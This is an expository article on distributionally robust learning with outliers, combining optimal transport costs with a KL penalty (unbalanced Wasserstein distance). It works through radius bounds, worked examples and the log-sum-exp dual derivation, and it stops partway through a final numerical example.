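# Distributionally robust learning against outliers with transport costs and a KL penalty

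## What is distributionally robust learning, and why do outliers upset it?

Distributionally robust learning trains a statistical model for conditions that may differ from those in the training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on the data at hand. Distributionally robust training considers a set of probability distributions close to the data and picks the model with the lowest worst-case error over that set. The field is usually called distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

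Real datasets also contain outliers, such as mistyped measurements or wrongly labelled images, and on such data DRO can do worse than the ordinary training it is meant to improve on. To address this, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, proposed letting an imagined adversary reweight the training points and then move them, with a separate penalty for each step. Both penalties had been used on their own before, and each has its own weakness.

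### Training against a worst case

Write θ for the parameters of a model and ℓ(θ, ξ) for its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a data point ξ. A training set of n points ζ₁, …, ζₙ defines the empirical distribution P̂, which puts weight 1/n on each point, outliers included. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), solves

min over θ of E_P̂[ℓ(θ, ζ)] = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, ζᵢ).

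The user will judge the model by a different quantity, E_P*[ℓ(θ, ξ)], which is the expected loss under the clean, outlier-free distribution P*.

Even without outliers, the training loss is too optimistic. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) explain why in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*. For any θ fixed in advance, the training loss averaged over random samples equals the true expected loss. But ERM uses the sample to select the θ with the lowest training loss, so on average that minimum is at or below the best true loss that any θ can reach. The true loss of the selected θ cannot be below that best value. The gap between its training loss and its true loss can be large in high dimensions.

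DRO replaces the single distribution P̂ with a neighbourhood of it:

min over θ of max over P in U of E_P[ℓ(θ, ξ)], with U = {P : D(P, P̂) ≤ ρ}.

Here D is a measure of distance between distributions, U is the ambiguity set, and ρ is its radius. We can picture an adversary who sees θ and then picks the distribution in U with the highest expected loss. When ρ = 0, the adversary has no choice of distribution, and the problem reduces to ERM.

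For example, suppose a model predicts a single number θ, the loss is the squared error, and 80% of the training points equal 0 and 20% equal 1. ERM gives the mean, θ = 0.2, with an average loss of 0.16. Now let the ambiguity set contain every distribution on 0 and 1 with at most 40% ones. If p is the share of ones, the expected loss is θ² + p(1 − 2θ), which rises with p when θ is below one half. The adversary therefore chooses p = 0.4, and the θ that minimizes the loss is then 0.4. Compared with the ERM solution, this raises the average training loss from 0.16 to 0.20 but lowers the worst-case loss from 0.28 to 0.24.

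### Reweighting points and moving them

Much depends on the choice of D. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log-ratio between the new distribution and the old one:

KL(P‖P̂) = E_P[log(dP/dP̂)],

and it is infinite if P puts any probability where P̂ has none. Since P̂ sits on n training points, every P at a finite KL divergence sits on those points too. If P gives them weights wᵢ, the formula becomes Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ), which is zero for equal weights and log n when a single point carries everything. An adversary with a KL budget can therefore change how much each existing point counts, and nothing else. In the example, raising the share of ones from 20% to 40% costs 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.8), or about 0.105.

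Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that when the budget is small, the adversary raises the weight of points whose loss exceeds the mean loss and lowers the weight of the rest. The worst-case loss is then roughly the training average plus √(2ρ · variance of the loss). At θ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.105, this approximation gives 0.27, close to the exact value of 0.28.

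A KL ball excludes every distribution that puts mass where the data have none. If no patient in the training set has a blood pressure of exactly 131, no distribution in the ball contains such a patient, however many have 130 or 132, because the KL divergence does not depend on where points lie in space. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives this limitation as a reason to consider alternatives.

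Optimal transport takes account of exactly that. It starts from a transport cost c(ξ, ζ), the price of moving one unit of probability between the points ζ and ξ, which is zero when the two coincide. The distance between distributions is the price of the cheapest plan for turning one into the other:

OT(P, P̂) = min over γ of E_γ[c(ξ, ζ)],

where γ runs over all joint distributions whose two marginals are P and P̂. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as reshaping one pile of sand into another, with γ as the instruction for how much sand to carry from each place to each other place. When c is the ordinary distance between points, the result is the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁.

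A transport adversary can move mass anywhere, including places with no data, at a cost equal to the mass times the distance moved. Raising the share of ones from 20% to 40% means moving 0.2 of the mass a distance of 1, at a transport cost of 0.2. If the two groups lay at 0 and 100, the same change would have a transport cost of 20, while its KL divergence would still be 0.105. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can shift every point by 0.2 but can move only 0.2% of the mass between groups 100 apart. Transport therefore suits small disturbances of individual points but handles changes in the mix of distant groups badly.

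For linear classifiers with losses such as the logistic loss, if the transport cost is the distance between inputs and the adversary cannot change labels, the worst-case loss equals the average training loss plus ρ‖θ‖, a penalty on the size of the parameters. Blanchet, Li and colleagues state this as an exact identity for a general radius ρ, so the radius is also the strength of the penalty.

### Outliers and the size of a transport ball

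The standard description of outliers comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. A fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the clean distribution and the remaining fraction ε from an arbitrary one:

P̂ = (1 − ε) · clean + ε · arbitrary.

The contamination fraction ε is below one half, and the arbitrary part can lie anywhere. Huber's model describes the distribution that generates the data, but a finite training set can be split in the same way. In harsher models, an adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to εn points of their choosing.

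Suppose every outlier lies at distance D from every clean point, and let the clean sample be the dataset without its outliers. The clean sample has no mass where the outliers are, so any plan that transports P̂ to the clean sample must move the outliers' mass, a fraction ε of the total, a distance D. This costs at least εD. A plan that spreads that mass evenly over the clean points and moves nothing else costs exactly εD, so W₁ = εD. With ε = 0.1 and D = 100, W₁ is 10. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and takes the square root, is √ε · D, or about 32.

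A transport ball around P̂ must therefore have a radius of at least 10 to contain the clean sample. That is a very large radius if the clean points lie within a unit or so of each other. The ball then also contains the distribution with twice as many outliers, because moving another tenth of the data out to the outliers has a transport cost of 10 as well. It also contains every distribution that shifts all the points by 10 units in any direction. Wang and colleagues object to plain Wasserstein DRO on contaminated data because a radius large enough to include the clean distribution also includes distributions that will never occur in practice, and the model has to be trained against all of them.

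In logistic regression, this can produce a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose clean inputs have length at most 1, outliers lie 100 away, and the two labels occur in equal proportion among clean points and outliers, so that no label needs to change. The penalty is then 10‖θ‖. Starting from θ = 0, the average logistic loss falls by at most half the average input length for each unit of ‖θ‖. That average length is at most 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 101 = 11, so the loss falls at a rate of at most 5.5 while the penalty rises at a rate of 10. Because the objective is convex, θ = 0 is the best solution, and the trained classifier gives both labels a probability of one half on every input.

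Nothing in the calculation caps D, so a single badly placed point can make the radius arbitrarily large. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2020) starts from the same problem, that adversarially placed outliers can raise the classical transport distance without limit. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) attributes this to the requirement that the plan's marginals match both distributions exactly, which forces the plan to carry all of the mass, including the outliers. A smaller radius doesn't help, because the ball then excludes the clean distribution and the worst-case loss no longer bounds the loss on that distribution. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) point to simple regression problems in which contamination drives the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO to infinity. Excess risk is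 the difference between the chosen model's loss and the best model's loss on the true distribution.

The KL penalty for removing a point does not depend on the point's location, which is why Wang and colleagues add a KL term to the transport cost. But including the clean distribution in the ambiguity set is not enough, because the adversary can choose another distribution in the set.

### Corruption before training and shift after it

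Robust statistics deals with data that were corrupted before the statistician saw them, whereas DRO assumes the data are sound and guards against conditions changing after the model is fixed. The terms are easy to confuse because, as Kuhn and colleagues note, Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues separate the two by the order of moves. In DRO the statistician moves first and the adversary replies, so caution is in order and the problem is a min-max. In robust statistics the adversary has already moved, and the corrupted data still carry information about the clean distribution. The statistician can look for a plausible corrected version Q of the data and fit the model to that:

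min over θ of min over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)],

where R is a set of candidate corrections near P̂. This min-min problem is optimistic, since it settles on the correction under which the model fits best. With a suitable R it recovers familiar outlier-resistant estimators, and the sample median is one of them.

Robust statistics and DRO treat a high-loss point in opposite ways. Suppose we have ten readings, nine of them 0 and one of them 100, and estimate the average reading under squared error. ERM gives 10. A statistician who may discard one reading as corrupt drops the 100 and gets 0. A DRO adversary who may double the weight of any reading raises the weight of the 100 from 0.1 to 0.2, and the estimate becomes 20.

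If the 100 is a typing error, the right answer is 0, and DRO's estimate is twice as far from it as that of ordinary training. If the 100 represents a real minority of patients whose share will grow, 20 is the prudent estimate, and an estimate of 0 would leave out the people the method should protect. A high loss can be a sign of either an error or a neglected group, and the ten numbers are the same in both cases, so the data alone cannot show which it is. Wang and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can reliably select a model from contaminated data without some prior knowledge of the clean distribution.

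In KL-based DRO, a multiplier controls how steeply the weights rise with the loss. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites earlier work that made this multiplier negative and obtained models that withstand corrupted training data. The weights then fall as the loss rises, so the method protects against corruption by giving up the protection DRO was designed to provide.

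In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters in practice on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records with ERM and with two DRO methods that reweight points, CVaR (which trains on the worst-fitting share of the data) and a version based on the χ² divergence. Both DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ERM, on average and on the worst-off of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO methods' training loss fell smoothly, which suggests that the optimiser was not at fault.

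The team then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. This alone is weak evidence about outliers, because the procedure removes whatever is hard to fit, and a method that concentrates on hard points will do better without them. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove all the outliers or keep all the good records. In a more convincing test, they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, so they knew which records they had corrupted. ERM suffered slightly, while both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again. *Contextures* (2025) also concludes, from experiments on COMPAS, that outliers harm DRO far more than they harm ERM. These experiments cover pure reweighting with CVaR and χ², without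 a transport cost or KL, but a KL adversary also puts extra weight on the points with the largest losses, which is the mechanism behind the failure.

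## How are transport cost and a KL penalty combined into one distance?

The unbalanced Wasserstein distance adds the two prices together. To turn the empirical distribution P̂ into some other distribution P, the adversary first reweights the training points, which gives an intermediate distribution P̄, and then moves the probability in P̄ until it matches P. The distance is the total price of the cheapest such route:

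UW(P‖P̂) = min over P̄ and γ of { E_γ[c(ξ, ζ)] + β KL(P̄‖P̂) }.

Here γ is a transport plan between P and P̄. For any given P̄, the best γ yields the ordinary transport cost OT(P, P̄), so the definition shortens to

UW(P‖P̂) = min over P̄ of { OT(P, P̄) + β KL(P̄‖P̂) }.

The KL penalty confines P̄ to the training points, so choosing P̄ means choosing n weights that sum to one. One unit of KL divergence adds as much to the distance as β units of transport cost, so the effect of β depends on how far apart the data points are.

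### A worked example with three points

In this example, three training points lie at 0, 1 and 10, each with weight 1/3, and the transport cost is the ordinary distance. The point at 10 is an outlier. The target distribution P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1.5.

Neither the KL divergence nor the transport cost works well alone. The KL divergence from P̂ to P is infinite because P has mass at 1.5, where there is no training point. The transport cost is 3.083, of which 2.833 comes from moving the outlier's third of the mass from 10 to 1.5.

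When the two are combined with β = 1, reweighting the points from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) adds a KL penalty of ½ log(3/2) + ½ log(3/2), or 0.405. Moving the half of the mass at 1 to 1.5 adds a transport cost of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The total is 0.655, about a fifth of the transport cost without reweighting.

Keeping a tiny weight on the outlier makes the total slightly smaller than removing it completely. If w is the outlier's weight in P̄, it contributes w log(3w) to the KL divergence, and the slope of that function tends to −∞ as w approaches 0. A small enough positive weight therefore always reduces the KL penalty by more than it increases the transport cost. The total is smallest when P̄ leaves a weight of 0.00017 at 10, which is then transported to 1.5.

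Baptista, Birmpa and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal optimal transport divergences*, prove the general rule. The cheapest weights are unique, and they have the form

wᵢ ∝ exp(−ψ(ζᵢ)/β),

where ψ(ζᵢ) is the amount that an extra unit of mass at ζᵢ would add to the transport bill. In the example ψ is 8 higher at 10 than at 1, because mass at 10 has to travel 8.5 and mass at 1 only 0.5. With β = 1 the outlier keeps a weight e⁻⁸ times that of its neighbour, and with β = 10 it keeps e⁻⁰·⁸, or 45%. The whole solution changes with β as follows.

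| β | Weights in P̄ at 0, 1 and 10 | Price of reweighting | Price of moving | UW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.250 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.000 | 0.404 | 0.251 | 0.655 |
| 10 | 0.433, 0.391, 0.176 | 0.633 | 1.725 | 2.358 |
| 100 | 0.344, 0.341, 0.315 | 0.080 | 2.923 | 3.003 |

At β = 10, deleting all of the outlier's mass has a total cost of 4.305, which is more than the cost of transporting it all. Deleting part of the mass and transporting the rest has the lowest total cost.

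The order of the steps changes the total. If the adversary first moved the point from 1 to 1.5, while it still held a third of the mass, the transport cost would be 0.167 and the KL penalty for reweighting afterwards would be 0.405. The total would be 0.572, compared with 0.655 for reweighting first, so moving before reweighting would define a different distance.

### Transport with softened marginals

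The construction comes from unbalanced optimal transport, a theory whose original purpose had little to do with outliers. Ordinary transport only compares two piles of sand of equal mass, a requirement that *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls a major bottleneck. Two works of 2015 removed it by letting the plan miss its targets at a price: *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2015), and Liero, Mielke and Savaré (2015), in *Optimal Entropy-Transport problems and a new Hellinger-Kantorovich distance between positive measures*. In this theory the plan γ can be any non-negative measure, and the problem becomes

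min over γ ≥ 0 of ∫ c dγ + D₁(γ₁‖P) + D₂(γ₂‖P̂),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the marginals of the plan, and D₁ and D₂ penalise their deviation from P and P̂.

Liero and colleagues build each penalty from a convex function F(s), where s is the ratio of the plan's mass at a point to the prescribed mass there. Choosing F(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the KL divergence. If F is zero at s = 1 and infinite everywhere else, the plan must match the prescribed mass exactly, and the problem reduces to ordinary transport.

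Wang and colleagues obtain UW by using the exact-match function for P and the KL function for P̂. This keeps P fixed and lets the transport plan depart from P̂, subject to a KL penalty. They require every distribution to have total mass one, since the adversary chooses among probability distributions, so the terms −s + 1 in the KL function cancel. The word "unbalanced" in the name comes from the parent theory, although the total masses here are always equal.

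Earlier papers studied transport with one soft marginal under other names. *On the Convergence of Semi-Relaxed Sinkhorn* (2022) calls it semi-relaxed, and *Robust Barycenter Estimation using Semi-Unbalanced Neural Optimal Transport* (2024) calls it semi-unbalanced.

It makes sense to soften only the P̂ side, because that is where the outliers are. If the P side were softened too, the adversary could place a share δ of P any distance away, and the plan could ignore that share for a KL penalty of about β log(1/(1 − δ)). With an unbounded loss, the worst case over such a set would be infinite. Because P stays fixed, any mass the adversary places far from the training data incurs the full transport cost.

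A test on a different task supports the idea that softening a marginal protects against outliers on that side only. *Sinkhorn-CPD* (2026) aligns three-dimensional scans with a reference shape. Softening only the scan's marginal worked well when the outliers were in the scan but failed when they were in the reference shape. Of the four variants compared, only the one with both marginals softened still worked under heavy contamination. In the learning problem only the training data are contaminated, so one soft marginal should be enough.

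*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) compares several penalties and describes KL's effect as a smooth multiplicative rescaling, which is the exponential shrinkage seen in the three-point example. Total variation penalizes each unit of discarded mass equally, so the plan tends to either carry a piece of mass or drop it. Wang and colleagues chose KL because it lets them derive a dual formula, the log-sum-exp of adversarial losses.

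### The same distance in adversarial training

The same formula had appeared before, in work with a different purpose. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, a paper first released in 2023, wanted to train image classifiers that withstand adversarial samples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. For an information divergence D they define

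D^c(P‖P̂) = min over P̄ of { D(P̄‖P̂) + OT(P̄, P) }.

With D = KL, the only difference from UW is the place of the scale factor. Dividing the transport cost by β and multiplying the whole expression by β gives

β · KL^{c/β}(P‖P̂) = β · min over P̄ of { KL(P̄‖P̂) + OT(P̄, P)/β } = UW(P‖P̂).

The distributions with UW at most ρ are therefore those with KL^{c/β} at most ρ/β, so results about either distance carry over to the other. Birrell and Ebrahimi allow D to be any of a wide class of divergences. They also allow data on unbounded spaces, while Wang and colleagues assume a bounded one. Baptista and colleagues developed their divergence for generative modelling, and it equals UW without rescaling when its information divergence is KL.

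Birrell and Ebrahimi want the reweighting to concentrate training on the images that an attacker can most easily corrupt, which have high adversarial loss. Wang and colleagues want it to reduce the influence of outliers, which often have high loss too. Both training papers use the same adversary, so the distance by itself cannot serve both aims.

### Properties of the distance

UW is never negative, because the transport cost and the KL penalty are both nonnegative. If moving mass between distinct points always has a positive cost, UW is zero only when P = P̂. This is because UW can be zero only if both terms are zero. A zero KL penalty implies P̄ = P̂, and a zero transport cost then implies P = P̄ = P̂.

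The distance UW(P‖P̂) is also convex in P. Suppose the intermediate distributions P̄₁ and P̄₂ attain the minimum for P₁ and P₂. For the equal mixture of P₁ and P₂, we can use the equal mixture of P̄₁ and P̄₂ as the intermediate distribution and average the two transport plans. The transport cost is then the average of the two transport costs, and the KL penalty is at most the average of the two penalties because KL divergence is convex. Since the distance to the mixture is a minimum over all such choices, it is at most the average of the distances to P₁ and P₂. The ambiguity set {P : UW(P‖P̂) ≤ ρ} is therefore convex, and the adversary maximises an expected loss, which is linear in P, over a convex set.

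Two particular choices of P̄ give an upper bound. Setting P̄ = P̂ skips the reweighting and leaves only the transport cost, while setting P̄ = P skips the move and leaves only the KL price. Hence

UW(P‖P̂) ≤ min{ OT(P, P̂), β KL(P‖P̂) }.

A UW ball of radius ρ thus contains the whole transport ball of radius ρ and the whole KL ball of radius ρ/β. Baptista and colleagues consider this an advantage for ambiguity sets, because the transport ball can miss heavy-tailed distributions and the KL ball misses every distribution with mass outside the data. For training, however, it is a drawback. At equal radius, the UW adversary can choose every distribution available to the transport adversary and others besides, so its worst case is at least as bad. Switching from transport to UW therefore makes the model less cautious only if it permits a smaller radius.

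UW is not symmetric. Let P̂ have half its mass at 0 and half at 100, and let P have all its mass at 0. Then UW(P‖P̂) is at most β log 2, or 0.69 for β = 1, since the adversary can take the weight off the point at 100. In the opposite direction, P has no mass at 100 to reweight, so half of the mass must travel a distance of 100, and UW(P̂‖P) = 50. Removing a distant group therefore adds much less to UW than creating one, which suits data with outliers because the clean distribution differs from P̂ by the removal of a group.

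Baptista et al. and Birrell and Ebrahimi both prove that UW rises to OT(P, P̂) as β goes to infinity, and that UW/β rises to KL(P‖P̂) as β goes to zero. In the three-point example, UW is 3.003 at β = 100, close to the transport cost of 3.083. UW/β is 0.655 at β = 1 and 2.91 at β = 0.1, and it grows without limit as β goes to zero, consistent with the infinite KL divergence.

A small β is risky because the KL divergence of any reweighting of n points is at most log n. Every distribution on the training points, including one with all its mass on the worst outlier, therefore lies within β log n of P̂. With 1,000 points and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.69, so a radius of 0.7 would let the adversary put all the weight on any single training point. *Sinkhorn-CPD* reports a similar effect in scan-alignment experiments over a grid of 25 settings with 20 trials each. Accuracy was insensitive to the KL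 weights over a broad range around 1 but worsened at 0.1 and below, because the marginal constraints became too weak to guide the alignment.

### How large the radius must be

A transport ball has to grow with the distance to the outliers to contain the clean distribution P*. With UW, the part of the radius that accounts for outliers has an upper bound that does not depend on where they lie.

The proof takes two steps. UW is a minimum over all P̄, so any particular P̄ gives an upper bound:

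UW(P*‖P̂) ≤ OT(P*, P̄) + β KL(P̄‖P̂).

Now let P̄ be the clean sample, which is the dataset without its outliers. It puts a weight of 1/((1 − ε)n) on each of the (1 − ε)n clean points and zero on the rest. Each clean point's weight has risen from 1/n by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), so the log-ratio is log(1/(1 − ε)) at every point that still counts, and so is its average. Therefore

UW(P*‖P̂) ≤ OT(P*, clean sample) + β log(1/(1 − ε)).

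Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, state the bound without evaluating the KL term. They argue that the term stays small because the KL divergence measures only relative differences. Calculating the term confirms this. It is 0.051β when 5% of the points are outliers, 0.105β at 10% and 0.223β at 20%, and it stays below 0.693β for any contamination fraction under one half.

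If every outlier lies at distance D from every clean point, the distance from P̂ to the clean sample has an exact formula. Suppose P̄ leaves a total weight q on the outliers. Moving it costs qD, and the best way to share the remaining weight among the clean points is evenly. Minimising over q gives

UW(clean sample‖P̂) = −β log(1 − ε + ε e^(−D/β)).

When a fraction ε of the data are outliers at distance D, the combined distance is about εD, the transport cost, for small D and levels off at β log(1/(1 − ε)) as D grows. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, it is 0.065 at D = 1, 0.100 at D = 3, and 0.105 at D = 10 and beyond. Transport alone would give 0.1, 0.3 and 1 at D = 1, 3 and 10. β therefore sets the distance at which a point starts to count as an outlier. At this ε, deleting a stray point gives a smaller total than transporting it once D exceeds β by a few per cent.

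Other divergences behave the same way. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* relaxes one marginal constraint by setting a hard limit on the χ² divergence instead of adding a KL penalty. When outliers make up a fraction ε of the data, it recommends a limit of ε/(2(1 − ε)), which is exactly the χ² divergence that results from deleting them. With that limit, its bound on the robust distance reduces to the transport distance between the clean data and the target.

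The other term, OT(P*, clean sample), remains in full. Part of it is sampling error, which plain Wasserstein DRO has to cover even on perfect data. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* gives the usual rate of decrease as n^(−1/d) for data in d dimensions. With 10,000 points in ten dimensions, that factor is 0.4, nearly four times the 0.105 that outliers add when β = 1, so in high dimensions outliers may account for the smaller part of the radius. The term also includes any difference between the population that supplied the clean points and the one on which the user will judge the model. It grows, too, if a malicious party has replaced the most informative good points, because the remaining ones are then a biased sample.

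In the previous section's example, with 10% of the points 100 units away, the radius needed to reach the clean sample falls from 10 to 0.105 at β = 1. An adversary limited to the smaller radius can shift all the points by at most about a tenth of a unit, which rules out the far-fetched distributions that made the trained classifier ignore its input.

The KL penalty does not exclude distributions with more outliers. Raising the outlier share from 10% to 20% gives a KL divergence of 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9), or 0.044, which is less than half the 0.105 for deleting the outliers. With a budget of 0.105β, the adversary can raise the share to about 26%. No choice of β or ρ avoids this, because both penalties scale with β, and when the outlier share ε is small, the KL divergence is about 0.39ε for doubling the outliers and about ε for deleting them. Any UW ball large enough to reach the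 clean sample by deleting a small share of distant outliers therefore also contains a distribution with twice as many of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the set cannot exclude distributions close to the contaminated data, so they subtract from the loss an outlier score h(ξ), which must come from outside knowledge.

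## How does the adversary's problem become a log-sum-exp?

For every candidate model, the adversary has to search all probability distributions on the data space, and no computer can try them one by one. The search becomes manageable when each unit of the unbalanced Wasserstein distance has a fixed price λ. The adversary then solves the penalised problem

sup over P of { E_P[L(θ, ξ)] − λ UW(P‖P̂) },

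where sup (supremum) means the maximum, or the smallest upper bound if there is no maximum. L is the function that the adversary wants to make large. It is the loss ℓ, or ℓ − h if the user supplies an outlier score h. The constrained problem, which forbids distances above ρ instead of charging for them, needs a further argument.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed λ, the supremum equals

τ log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(f_λ(ζᵢ)/τ) ], with temperature τ = λβ,

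where

f_λ(ζ) = sup over ξ of { L(θ, ξ) − λ c(ξ, ζ) }.

The adversarial loss f_λ(ζ), called the c-transform in transport theory, is the highest loss the adversary can reach by moving ζ to some destination ξ, after subtracting the transport cost. It is never below L(θ, ζ), because leaving ζ in place has zero transport cost. The outer expression is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, or log-sum-exp. This replaces the search over distributions with n searches, each for a single destination, and one formula that combines their results.

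### Choosing a destination for each point

UW is itself a minimum, over the intermediate distribution P̄ and the transport plan γ. Subtracting λ times a minimum is the same as adding the maximum of its negative, so the two searches merge into one:

sup over P, P̄ and γ of { E_P[L(θ, ξ)] − λ E_γ[c(ξ, ζ)] − τ KL(P̄‖P̂) }.

The two searches merge because both serve the adversary, who wants a high loss and a low penalty. If the inner search worked against the adversary, swapping the order would need a minimax theorem, and such theorems usually require some convexity. The penalised formula doesn't need convexity, so L can be non-convex, like the loss of a neural network.

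The plan γ determines P, which is the distribution of its destinations, so the adversary only has to choose P̄ and a plan that starts from it. Any such plan amounts to drawing an origin ζ from P̄ and then drawing a destination ξ from a distribution γ_ζ that depends on ζ. Wang and colleagues assume that this split exists, but it always does in their setting, a closed and bounded subset of ℝᵈ. For a finite dataset, for example, P̄ puts weights wᵢ on the training points ζᵢ, and γᵢ is the part of the plan that starts at ζᵢ, divided by wᵢ.

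In terms of the weights and the γᵢ, the adversary's problem is

sup over w and γ₁, …, γₙ of Σᵢ wᵢ { E_{ξ∼γᵢ}[L(θ, ξ) − λ c(ξ, ζᵢ)] − τ log(n wᵢ) }.

Each γᵢ appears in one term of the sum and has no effect on the others. The adversary can therefore pick destinations one point at a time, whatever the weights are. An average over random destinations cannot exceed the value at the best destination, which is f_λ(ζᵢ), and sending all of the point's mass to a maximiser achieves that value. Splitting the mass between a destination worth 3 and one worth 5, for example, is worse than sending everything to the second. What remains is a problem about weights alone:

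sup over w of { Σᵢ wᵢ f_λ(ζᵢ) − τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) }.

The transport cost now enters only through f_λ. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025) prove that this reduction holds for any information divergence that is convex in its first argument, so the penalised problem with loss L and the combined distance has the same value as the penalised problem with loss f_λ and the divergence alone.

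### Do the best destinations exist?

The argument assumed that each point has a best destination. A function attains its maximum on a closed and bounded set if it is upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. Wang and colleagues assume that L is continuous and that the cost c is lower semicontinuous (the mirror-image property), so L − λc is upper semicontinuous and a maximiser exists. Their proof uses these continuity assumptions and the bounded space, in addition to the split of the plan, which they describe as the only assumption the theorem needs. The proof does not require L to be differentiable or concave.

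The formula still holds if no destination attains the supremum, because the adversary can choose a destination whose value is within any δ > 0 of the supremum and let δ shrink to zero. In that case no worst-case distribution exists, but a sequence of distributions can approach the formula's value.

With n training points, any list of n destinations is a valid rule for moving them. When the reference distribution is continuous, for example when it describes a whole population instead of a sample, the map from origins to destinations must be measurable for its expected loss to be defined. Maximisers picked separately for uncountably many origins need not form a measurable map.

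Kuhn and colleagues resolve this for an upper semicontinuous loss by showing that f_λ is measurable and that measurable maps bring the expected value as close as desired to E[f_λ(ζ)]. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* obtains its measurable choices from the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which guarantees a measurable way to pick one point from each of a family of closed sets, provided that the sets vary measurably.

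Much weaker conditions are enough. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) proves that swapping the supremum and the expectation is valid exactly when the space satisfies a measurable projection condition and a weak measurable selection condition. The selection condition is weak because it allows a random choice from a distribution γ_ζ over good destinations instead of a single destination. Birrell and Ebrahimi allow any measurable loss that is bounded below or bounded above, on any complete separable metric space. Ordinary losses satisfy this because they are never negative. Subtracting an outlier score may make L unbounded in both directions on an unbounded space, and then their theorem does not apply directly. On a bounded space, a continuous L is bounded, so this problem does not arise.

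### The Gibbs variational formula

The adversary still has to choose the weights. Write fᵢ for f_λ(ζᵢ). The Gibbs variational formula, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, gives the answer for any numbers f₁, …, fₙ:

max over w of { Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ − τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) } = τ log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(fᵢ/τ) ].

Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, trace it to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs in 1902. The word "temperature" comes from the same source. A physical system at temperature τ occupies states with weights of this exponential form, with −fᵢ as the energy.

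For the proof, call the right-hand side V and define the weights

wᵢ* = (1/n) exp((fᵢ − V)/τ).

They sum to one, by the definition of V. Taking logarithms gives fᵢ = V + τ log(n wᵢ*). If we substitute this into the adversary's objective, the factors of n cancel, and for any weights w

Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ − τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) = V − τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(wᵢ/wᵢ*) = V − τ KL(w‖w*).

A KL divergence is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore V, and only the weights w* reach it. This completes the proof of the penalised dual.

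The identity also gives the exact loss from choosing other weights, τ KL(w‖w*). Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives the same short proof, with the signs reversed, for an economic problem. A decision-maker who distrusts their probability model evaluates each option under the least favourable alternative, with a KL penalty on departures from the model. In finance, the right-hand side of the Gibbs formula is the entropic risk measure, which Kuhn and colleagues list among the standard ways to score an uncertain loss.

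### The worst-case distribution

The two steps together describe what the adversary does. Each training point ζᵢ moves to a maximiser ξᵢ* of L(θ, ξ) − λ c(ξ, ζᵢ), and its weight changes from 1/n to

wᵢ* = exp(f_λ(ζᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f_λ(ζⱼ)/τ).

The worst-case distribution P* puts weight wᵢ* on ξᵢ* for each i. The weights are unique, but a point can have several equally good destinations.

These weights have the same exponential form as the cost-minimizing weights in the previous section, with −f_λ(ζᵢ)/λ in place of the extra transport cost ψ(ζᵢ). The minus sign appears because the adversary gains by putting more mass on points with high adversarial loss.

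A small example shows the size of the effect. A dataset has ten points. Under the current model nine of them have a loss of 1, and the tenth, an outlier, has a loss of 21. Suppose that moving is too expensive to be worthwhile, so each adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss, and let τ = 10. The plain average is

(9 · 1 + 21)/10 = 3.0.

For the log-sum-exp, exp(1/10) is 1.105 and exp(21/10) is 8.166. The average of the ten exponentials is 1.811, and

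10 · log(1.811) = 5.94.

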